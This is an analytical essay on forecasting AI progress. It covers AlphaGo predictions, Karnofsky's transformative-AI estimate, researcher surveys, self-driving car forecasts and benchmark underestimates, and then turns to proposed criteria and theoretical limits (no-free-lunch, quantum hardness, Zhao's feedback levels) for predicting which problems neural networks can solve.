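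Brundage argued that most of the surprise about Go came from poor forecasting. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, so the claim that experts expected another decade relied on a few people's impressions. Research on forecasting had found that explicit models usually beat intuition. About a year before the Lee match, experts at a gathering on AI in games had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

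The day before the Lee match, Brundage made his own forecast, using ratings DeepMind had published for versions of AlphaGo that ran on different numbers of GPUs with two seconds of thinking time per move. He extended the trend to roughly five minutes per move and got a rating of around 3,500, about the same as Lee's. He assumed that extra computing would keep helping as much as before, which was uncertain, but this crude calculation suggested that AlphaGo had a good chance even without better algorithms.

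Yamashita's forecast may have been partly lucky, though, and it is easy to pick out the best forecast afterwards. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015. AlphaGo may therefore have been a few years ahead of the trend. But that trend came from small teams with modest hardware, so it wasn't a fair guide to what a large company could do.

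Forecasters also had plenty of warning from Go programs. Grace estimates that the programs reached the level of a human beginner by 1987 and passed the best player in 2017, at least 30 years later. AlphaGo went from Fan Hui's level to Lee Sedol's in five months, but anyone who had followed the earlier programs could see that they already played as well as strong amateurs.

### Karnofsky's 10%

Two months after the Lee match, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then led, restates this as at least 10% by 2036. He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify, for example, by doing the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without human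 help and at a similar cost. He considered the 10% only moderately robust, but he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%.

Karnofsky's argument starts from two possible explanations of human intelligence. Activities such as reading scientific papers, designing experiments and writing clearly may each need a fundamentally different algorithm. AI would then advance through a very large number of specialised insights. Or the brain may reuse a small set of algorithms, in which case a few broadly applicable methods could bring rapid progress on many tasks at once. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both explanations. Most past progress in AI had looked specialised, but recent progress had provided more evidence for broad methods.

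That evidence came mainly from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. On a standard image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. On a set of recorded telephone conversations, the transcription error rate fell from about 24% to 8%. The same general approach was spreading to Atari games, translation and image description.

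Go was on this list. Karnofsky wrote that it was "debatable" whether AlphaGo's performance was surprising, given the investment and hardware behind it. He counted it as another case of deep learning helping a program beat top humans. The range of tasks mattered more to his argument than the difficulty of any one of them.

Karnofsky also asked what AI still lacked. His main technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were all early in their careers. They worked with three others to list kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, and one solution might cover several of the problems. Karnofsky thought that deep learning plus one to three further breakthroughs of similar generality might be enough for transformative AI. Taken together, the researchers' views implied a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky said he could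 have given a much lower figure if their list had been longer and more varied.

This reasoning is more careful than generalising from one win, but it has weaknesses. The main advisers were Karnofsky's friends, and he admitted they weren't a representative sample. A list of known problems also leaves out those that nobody has thought of. He didn't publish the detailed discussions, so readers couldn't check them.

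Some people told Karnofsky to discount such forecasts because AI researchers had raised false alarms before. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past predictions to see whether researchers had over-hyped AI often enough to justify doing so. Karnofsky concluded from this study that researchers had overestimated progress in at least one early period but had been fairly cautious since the 1970s. He still thought people should discount researchers' enthusiasm somewhat.

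It is too early to score the forecast, and a single outcome won't say much about it anyway. If the yearly chance h is constant, a 10% chance over 20 years means

1 − (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.10

so h is about 0.5%. On those numbers, there was a 95% chance of seeing no transformative AI in the first ten years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better than humans. Each respondent either estimates how likely this is by several given dates or names the dates by which it reaches several given probabilities. The organisers combine the answers into one curve of probability over time, and the table gives the year when that curve reaches 50%.

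| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The series has no survey from before AlphaGo, so it can't show whether AlphaGo changed researchers' minds. AlphaZero, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 all appeared between the first two surveys, and the median forecast moved by only one year. Researchers may have expected roughly that progress, or good news in some areas may have offset disappointment in others. Their attitudes changed more than their forecasts, with the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rising from 49% to 69%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

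The median then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so language models are the most likely explanation. But the surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of GPT-4, the publicity around them or the surge in investment. The 2023 survey also invited authors from more conferences, and most of its respondents hadn't taken part in 2022. To measure the effect of one milestone, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after it.

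Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, covers a second question, about when machines will be able to do every occupation. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task, though it's hard to see how machines could do every task and not every occupation. The median for occupations had also moved, from 2164 in 2022.

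*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), adds that different framings of the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Language models drafted most of the report, and people directed and checked the work. It concludes that the move towards earlier dates is robust but the precise dates are not. This seems right, because framing can't explain a shift between surveys when both use the same framings. The effect of framing does suggest, though, that respondents are unsure of their dates.

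Surveys are also slow. AI Impacts collected the answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The answers predate the scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 and the proofs of famous conjectures.

Some of the 2023 respondents' forecasts can be checked by 2029, long before a forecast for 2047 can be. The respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself.

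### Self-driving cars

Karnofsky's list of important advances left out self-driving cars, because recent progress on them had impressed the public more than it had impressed AI researchers. Car companies were much more confident. Elon Musk of Tesla said in December 2015 that cars would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016, Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel or pedals for taxi services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. In April 2019, Musk predicted there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year.

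None of these predictions came true on time. The forecasters had cars to sell and investors to attract, so their dates are weaker evidence about expert opinion than the AI Impacts surveys. But they committed large sums to their plans, and many people outside the companies believed them.

Rare events were a large part of the difficulty with self-driving cars. Suppose an unusual situation, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry, occurs once in ten million miles. A fleet that has driven one million miles has only about a 10% chance of having met it. There are so many kinds of unusual situation that a car will regularly meet one its training data did not cover. Companies can generate more examples in simulators, but a traffic simulator has to imitate people's behaviour, while a Go simulator only has to apply the rules.

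Rare events also make safety hard to prove. In the United States, about 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. If a driverless car had the same rate p, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If self-driving cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, their chance of having caused none would fall to 5% after roughly 270 million miles, when about three deaths would be expected. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If they caused no deaths in that time, this would show only, with 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. Developers can learn faster from minor crashes, which are more common, but those may not have the same causes as fatal ones.

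In October 2023, for example, a car with a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then started to pull over with her trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next year.

Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. The companies choose where each service operates, which keeps the streets fairly similar to those they have prepared for. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself on every road in all weather. A forecast of driverless taxis in some cities by 2019 was only about a year early, but forecasts that the technology would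 quickly replace human drivers were wrong by much more.

Hinton's prediction about radiologists and forecasts about self-driving cars were too early for some of the same reasons. Reading a typical X-ray is much easier than reading X-rays from every hospital, and driving down a typical street is much easier than driving on every road.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Experts have also underestimated AI, especially on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was 2.3% according to the superforecasters and 8.6% according to the AI experts. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the superforecasters had given the actual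 outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

Repeated surprises of this kind in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single one. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Go and olympiad mathematics have answers that a program can check, whereas self-driving cars and X-ray classifiers must handle cases unlike those in their training data. So forecasters were too pessimistic where the conditional claim predicts success and too optimistic where it predicts trouble. But these are a few well-known cases, and people remember them partly because the forecasts were so wrong.

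Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters also place long-range milestones too late. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers in every mainly non-physical occupation. If good test scores don't carry over to real jobs, experts could greatly underestimate those scores and still be right that such a system is decades away.

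Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. For a forecaster with exactly these views, the probability of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is later than 2050.

### When forecasts move later

Metaculus forecasters can revise their predictions at any time, so their median should respond to milestones faster than a survey does. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecasts for AGI, including versions that require robotics, had shortened from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. But the medians moved later between late 2025 and July 2026. On 26 July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to meet a robotics requirement (about 1,900 forecasters).

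The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 more than doubled during those months. This gave forecasters who had already expected such a rise no reason to choose an earlier date.

Forecasts can also move later simply because time passes. Let F(t) be the probability that somebody originally gave to an event happening by time t. If it hasn't happened by then, and nothing else has changed their mind, their new median is the time m at which

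F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2

For example, suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to AGI arriving by July 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, their median moves later, to the date by which they had originally given it a 55% chance of arriving. If they think AGI has the same chance of arriving in each month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the median moves one month later for each month that passes. A milestone has to be better than expected just to keep the median where it was.

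Forecasts also depend on the exact terms of the question. For the "weakly general" question, a single system has to pass a conversation test, tests of language and mathematics, and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. Somebody has to run these tests on one system, so the date depends partly on whether anyone does. The median forecast could therefore move later even while the models kept improving.

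## Can we tell in advance which hard problems will yield?

Most forecasts of AI progress are guesses at a date. The conditional claim needs a forecast based on properties of a problem that anyone can check before a network has tried it. Researchers have proposed several lists of such properties, but some mathematical results limit what anyone can predict from such a list.

### Hassabis's criteria

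Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, listed what makes a problem suitable for AI:

- a vast number of possible combinations to search through
- a clear objective, so that a program can tell which of two candidates is better
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

A network learns from the data or the simulator which candidates are plausible, and a search guided by the objective covers mainly those. In Go the objective is to win. For a protein it might be to minimise free energy, as a folding chain tends to do. DeepMind also prefers problems whose solution would open new branches of research, as Hassabis and Manyika (2026) explain in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*.

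The size of the search space is little help in predicting which problems will yield. Requiring a large one mostly rules out problems small enough for a computer to try every possibility, and the requirement hardly applies to a chest X-ray, where the program may only have to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". It is easy to check in advance whether a problem has a clear objective, but much harder to judge whether it has "plenty of data". Hassabis says that the roughly 150,000 known protein structures were "just about enough" for AlphaFold, but nobody could have been sure of that without trying.

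At least one hopeless problem also meets the criteria. Breaking a modern cipher involves a vast number of possible keys, a clear test for the right one and unlimited examples. This exception shows that meeting all the criteria doesn't guarantee success, but it doesn't make the list useless, since Hassabis offers it only as a guide to what today's techniques can tackle.

### A conjecture about nature

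Later in the lecture, Hassabis went much further and conjectured that a learning algorithm on a classical (non-quantum) computer can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". If he is right, a forecaster mainly has to ask whether a problem comes from nature.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis argues that natural things have survived a kind of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution removes organisms that don't work, erosion wears away weak rock, and planets in unstable orbits collide or fly off. Whatever remains has a stable structure, which a network can perhaps learn.

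Stability helps a learner because old examples stay relevant and people can keep collecting them, as biologists did with protein structures. But a lasting pattern needn't be simple. An encrypted file can sit unchanged on a disk for decades without becoming any easier to read. Some short-lived things, such as storms, are also predictable for a while. Hassabis's own list of AI's successes in science includes weather forecasting, where the lasting pattern is the physics of the atmosphere.

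Hassabis has since put the idea more cautiously, telling Manyika that "maybe in the limit" classical systems could simulate or learn *most* natural systems. He also suspects that P ≠ NP and that some problems will remain impractical to solve without something like a quantum computer.

### Possible exceptions in quantum physics

Quantum physics is the obvious place to look for exceptions, because ordinary computers struggle to simulate many interacting quantum particles. *Can AI "Beat" Quantum Computing?* (2024), a blog post, is largely sympathetic to an earlier statement of Hassabis's idea. It points out that quantum computers also depend on structure, since they offer only modest speed-ups on problems without it. They offer much larger speed-ups on some problems that require exact answers, and the post raises the question of how many of those matter in practice.

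Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) gives a more precise answer. It argues that many unsolved questions in chemistry and physics may be no obstacle to AI, because a network could learn from examples that a quantum computer had generated. A classical learner might fail, however, on a physical quantity that meets these conditions:

- A quantum computer can calculate it efficiently.
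- An experiment, or at least an ideal quantum computer, can check a prediction of it.
- For randomly chosen settings of the system, classical computers find it hard to calculate on average.

Hashimoto and Kawachi (2026), in *Classical Hardness of Learning Functions of Hamiltonians*, prove that there are prediction tasks that a quantum computer can learn efficiently and a classical one can't. The proof assumes that classical computers can't efficiently factor large numbers of the kind used in encryption. Each example describes a quantum system built from a number N, which is the product of two primes, together with a guess about one binary digit of the smaller prime. The system runs Shor's algorithm, a fast quantum method of factoring, and accepts if the guess is right. The learner has to predict

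1 − 2p

where p is the probability that the system accepts. The answer is close to −1 for a right guess and close to 1 for a wrong one. If N is 21, for instance, the smaller prime is 3, or 11 in binary, so the answer is about −1 for the guess "the last digit is 1" and about 1 for "the last digit is 0". A classical program that predicted these values well for new numbers could read off the smaller prime digit by digit. Anyone can make training examples in bulk by choosing the primes first, but they don't make it feasible to factor a new N.

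Given the assumption about factoring, this result refutes Hassabis's conjecture if the conjecture covers every pattern that a physical device can generate. It does not refute a version limited to what nature produces unaided, because Hashimoto and Kawachi designed their systems around Shor's algorithm.

Neural networks can also fail on patterns that are easy to describe. Consider strings of 49 bits in which the number of ones is always even. Any 48 of the bits look random, so a learner that examines a few bits at a time finds no pattern. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a rule of this kind in simulated error records from a quantum error-correcting code. Once the error rate passed about 10.9%, a network trained on 49-bit records no longer learned the rule. The paper also proves that such patterns are hard for any learner restricted to questions about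 a few bits at a time. A short program that counts ones would find the rule immediately, so the result is evidence of a limit on ordinary network training, but not on every classical learning algorithm.

It's still unclear how often such cases occur in nature. *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (2025) proves a related limit but notes that the quantum states involved have "several peculiar properties", and leaves open the case of ordinary matter at its lowest energy. *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020) suggests that people may be able to understand nature at all because some natural systems are easy to learn. If so, the patterns scientists already know are a biased sample, because each was easy enough for someone to learn.

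### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some assumption about the world is unavoidable. In 1996 David Wolpert published what people now call the no-free-lunch theorem. For problems with yes-or-no answers, it implies that every learner L satisfies

average over all functions f of error(L, f) = ½

where f is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input, and the error is the share of wrong answers on inputs that L hasn't seen.

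Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, and each has the answer 0 or 1. A learner is given the answers for A and B and has to predict the answer for C. One learner always predicts the same answer as for B, and another always predicts the opposite.

| A, B, C | Copy B | Opposite of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |
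| 1, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight functions. A cleverer rule or more computing power wouldn't help, because for any answers to A and B, the table contains one function where C is 0 and one where C is 1.

Now suppose that the answer changes at most once along the row from A to C. That rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Copying B is then right for four of the remaining six functions, and saying the opposite is right for two. A weak assumption about the world is enough to make one learner right for twice as many functions as the other.

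The theorem therefore refutes the idea that a network with enough data and computing power could learn without assumptions. It doesn't refute the general claim, which concerns the problems people face. Hardly anyone believes that those problems are a random sample of all possible functions, most of which have no pattern. Hassabis accepts the theorem too. He told Manyika that no practical system can be the best at every possible task.

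### Why physics might supply the structure

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, first released in 2016, that the laws of physics supply the missing assumption. As an invented illustration, take all images of 30 by 30 pixels in which each pixel is black or white. There are 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹, such images, so a table with a separate probability for each would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. The probabilities of natural images might instead follow a simpler formula:

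log p(x) = c + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if pixel i is black and 0 if it is white, aᵢ and bᵢⱼ are adjustable numbers, and c makes the probabilities add up to one. Several features of physical laws keep such formulas short:

- They usually multiply only a few quantities together at a time. With single pixels and pairs of pixels, the formula needs 405,450 numbers besides c.
- Things mostly affect their immediate surroundings. If only neighbouring pixels interact, 2,640 numbers are enough.
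- The laws are the same everywhere. The formula then needs three numbers, for single pixels, horizontal neighbours and vertical neighbours.

Complicated things in nature also tend to form in stages, which suits a network with many layers. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick show that multiplying 20 numbers takes about a million units in a network with one hidden layer but only about 80 in a deep one.

This explains well how a fairly small network can *represent* natural patterns, but it doesn't show that training will find the right parameters. A laptop running a cipher obeys the same simple, local laws as everything else, yet its output is unlearnable. The argument is also limited to complete descriptions of a physical system, and a family survey leaves out nearly everything about the family's physical state.

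### Zhao's five levels of feedback

In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes what a network can represent from what it can learn. Zhao calls it a widespread misconception that networks will eventually solve any problem given enough hardware and data. In Zhao's view, the limit depends on how the task lets the learner tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Level | Feedback | Effect of scaling | Zhao's example |
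|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: rival hypotheses lead to identical observations | Impossible to succeed | The halting problem |
| 1 | Adversarial: the target shifts in response to the learner | Unstable | A ranking algorithm that people try to game |
| 2 | Noisy: single observations mislead, but many together don't | Depends on the data | Image classification |
| 3 | Indirect: evidence exposes wrong ideas but never confirms right ones | Converges without confirmation | Learning a formal language |
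| 4 | Direct: a checker judges every output at once | Predictable | Checking formal proofs |

The halting problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Zhao's example of noisy feedback is telling a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time. Doing this reliably takes about 10,000 flips, but it is always possible.

Before anyone trains a model, a forecaster can supposedly assign a task's level by asking whether any experiment can distinguish the competing hypotheses, whether the data change in response to the learner, whether the learner gets evidence both for and against its ideas, and whether a program can check every answer immediately. Zhao predicts that, for the same kind of model and amount of data, scaling will be more predictable for tasks at higher levels. A systematic violation of this order would count against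 the theory.

Zhao's main example is computer code. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects invalid programs and often identifies the faulty line. Zhao argues that the amount of training code can't fully explain the progress in coding, because there is even more ordinary text, yet progress on structured reasoning in ordinary language has been less reliable.

### Were the levels fitted to known results?

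Some of Zhao's classifications depend on which cases count as typical. Zhao puts the halting problem at Level 0, where no amount of scale helps, but also says that networks can learn to predict whether the programs people actually write will stop. In a 2025 competition, automated tools settled the question for all 2,057 test programs, and language models have done about as well on the same tests. The level therefore applies to a set of cases rather than the whole problem, so a forecaster has to know the cases before assigning it.

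Go is harder to classify. Self-play data change as the program learns, which suggests Level 1 and unstable scaling. Zhao puts many trial-and-error learning tasks at that level. But he attributes the success at Go to features, such as a clear result, that push a task towards Levels 3 and 4. Someone who didn't know that AlphaGo had won could have argued for either end of the scale.

Zhao has a better case with formal theorem proving. He puts it at Level 4 and predicts reliable progress, which fits well with the Lean-checked proofs of autumn 2026. He probably made the prediction before those proofs appeared, since his sources run only to early 2026. But he also writes that language models "cannot prove mathematical theorems". The two statements are compatible if he means that a network can't guarantee a proof without a separate checker, but a reader in early 2026 could have drawn opposite forecasts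 from them.

The hierarchy also leaves out irreducible error and distribution shift, two of the main causes of failure in the cases above. Zhao's formal definition of Level 2 assumes that a perfect answer is possible and that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training data. X-ray classification and the prediction of school grades both seem to belong at Level 2, but the theory does little to explain why networks are so much better at classifying X-rays. Ciphers are a problem for the top of the scale, because a program can check a proposed key at once.

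So the levels seem partly fitted to results that Zhao already knew. In a fair test, people who don't know the results would classify a hundred unsolved tasks and publish their answers before anyone trains a model. Zhao doesn't report such a test.

Belova and colleagues' criterion, that a field must already have precise concepts and rules, has a similar problem. Their examples range from proof languages to physical laws and maps of known facts. Nearly every science has something like these, so the criterion could fit almost any success.

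### Scoring the seven cases

The table scores all seven cases on five properties. "Stability" means the right answer for a given input stays the same over time. The outcome is how well networks have done against the best alternative, whether a person or a conventional program. All the scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Data | Simulator | Verifier | Stability | Low irreducible error | Outcome |
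|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Protein structure | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Chest X-rays | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
| Combinatorial optimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Life outcomes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Weak |
| Language models | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Strong |
| Research mathematics | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

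A condition matches a case if "yes" goes with a strong outcome, "partly" with a mixed one, or "no" with a weak one. By this count, low irreducible error matches five of the seven cases, data and stability match four each, and a simulator and a verifier match three each. Hassabis's combined requirement of data *or* a simulator also matches five, and it is more useful for forecasting because people can look for data and simulators beforehand, while the irreducible error is usually unknown.

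Combinatorial optimisation fits worst, because it has all five properties but the outcome has been mixed. Part of the reason is that the older methods were already strong. Conventional route-finding programs were close to perfect, whereas no Go program before AlphaGo could beat a professional without a handicap. None of the five properties measures how much room for improvement the older methods have left.

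Language models fit badly in the other direction, because they have no simulator and a verifier for only some tasks, yet they have succeeded at a very wide range of tasks. Predicting the next word has a large irreducible error, but that error matters little to someone who wants a bug fixed and doesn't mind how the model words its answer. Mathematics is a less certain success than the table suggests, since AI has failed at most of the open problems people have tried it on.

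These scores also benefit from hindsight. In 2016 a forecaster would probably have written "yes" for data on chest X-rays, since the failures at other hospitals became known only later. With that answer, Hassabis's requirement would match only four cases.

A cipher would have all of these properties, just as Go does, and no known test reliably shows beforehand which of the two a new problem resembles. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly notes that it took "massive empirical exploration" to find out which real-world data classical methods could learn. If a modest network beats guessing in a small trial and improves with more data, a larger one is worth trying. A failed trial is harder to interpret, because some abilities appear only in larger models.
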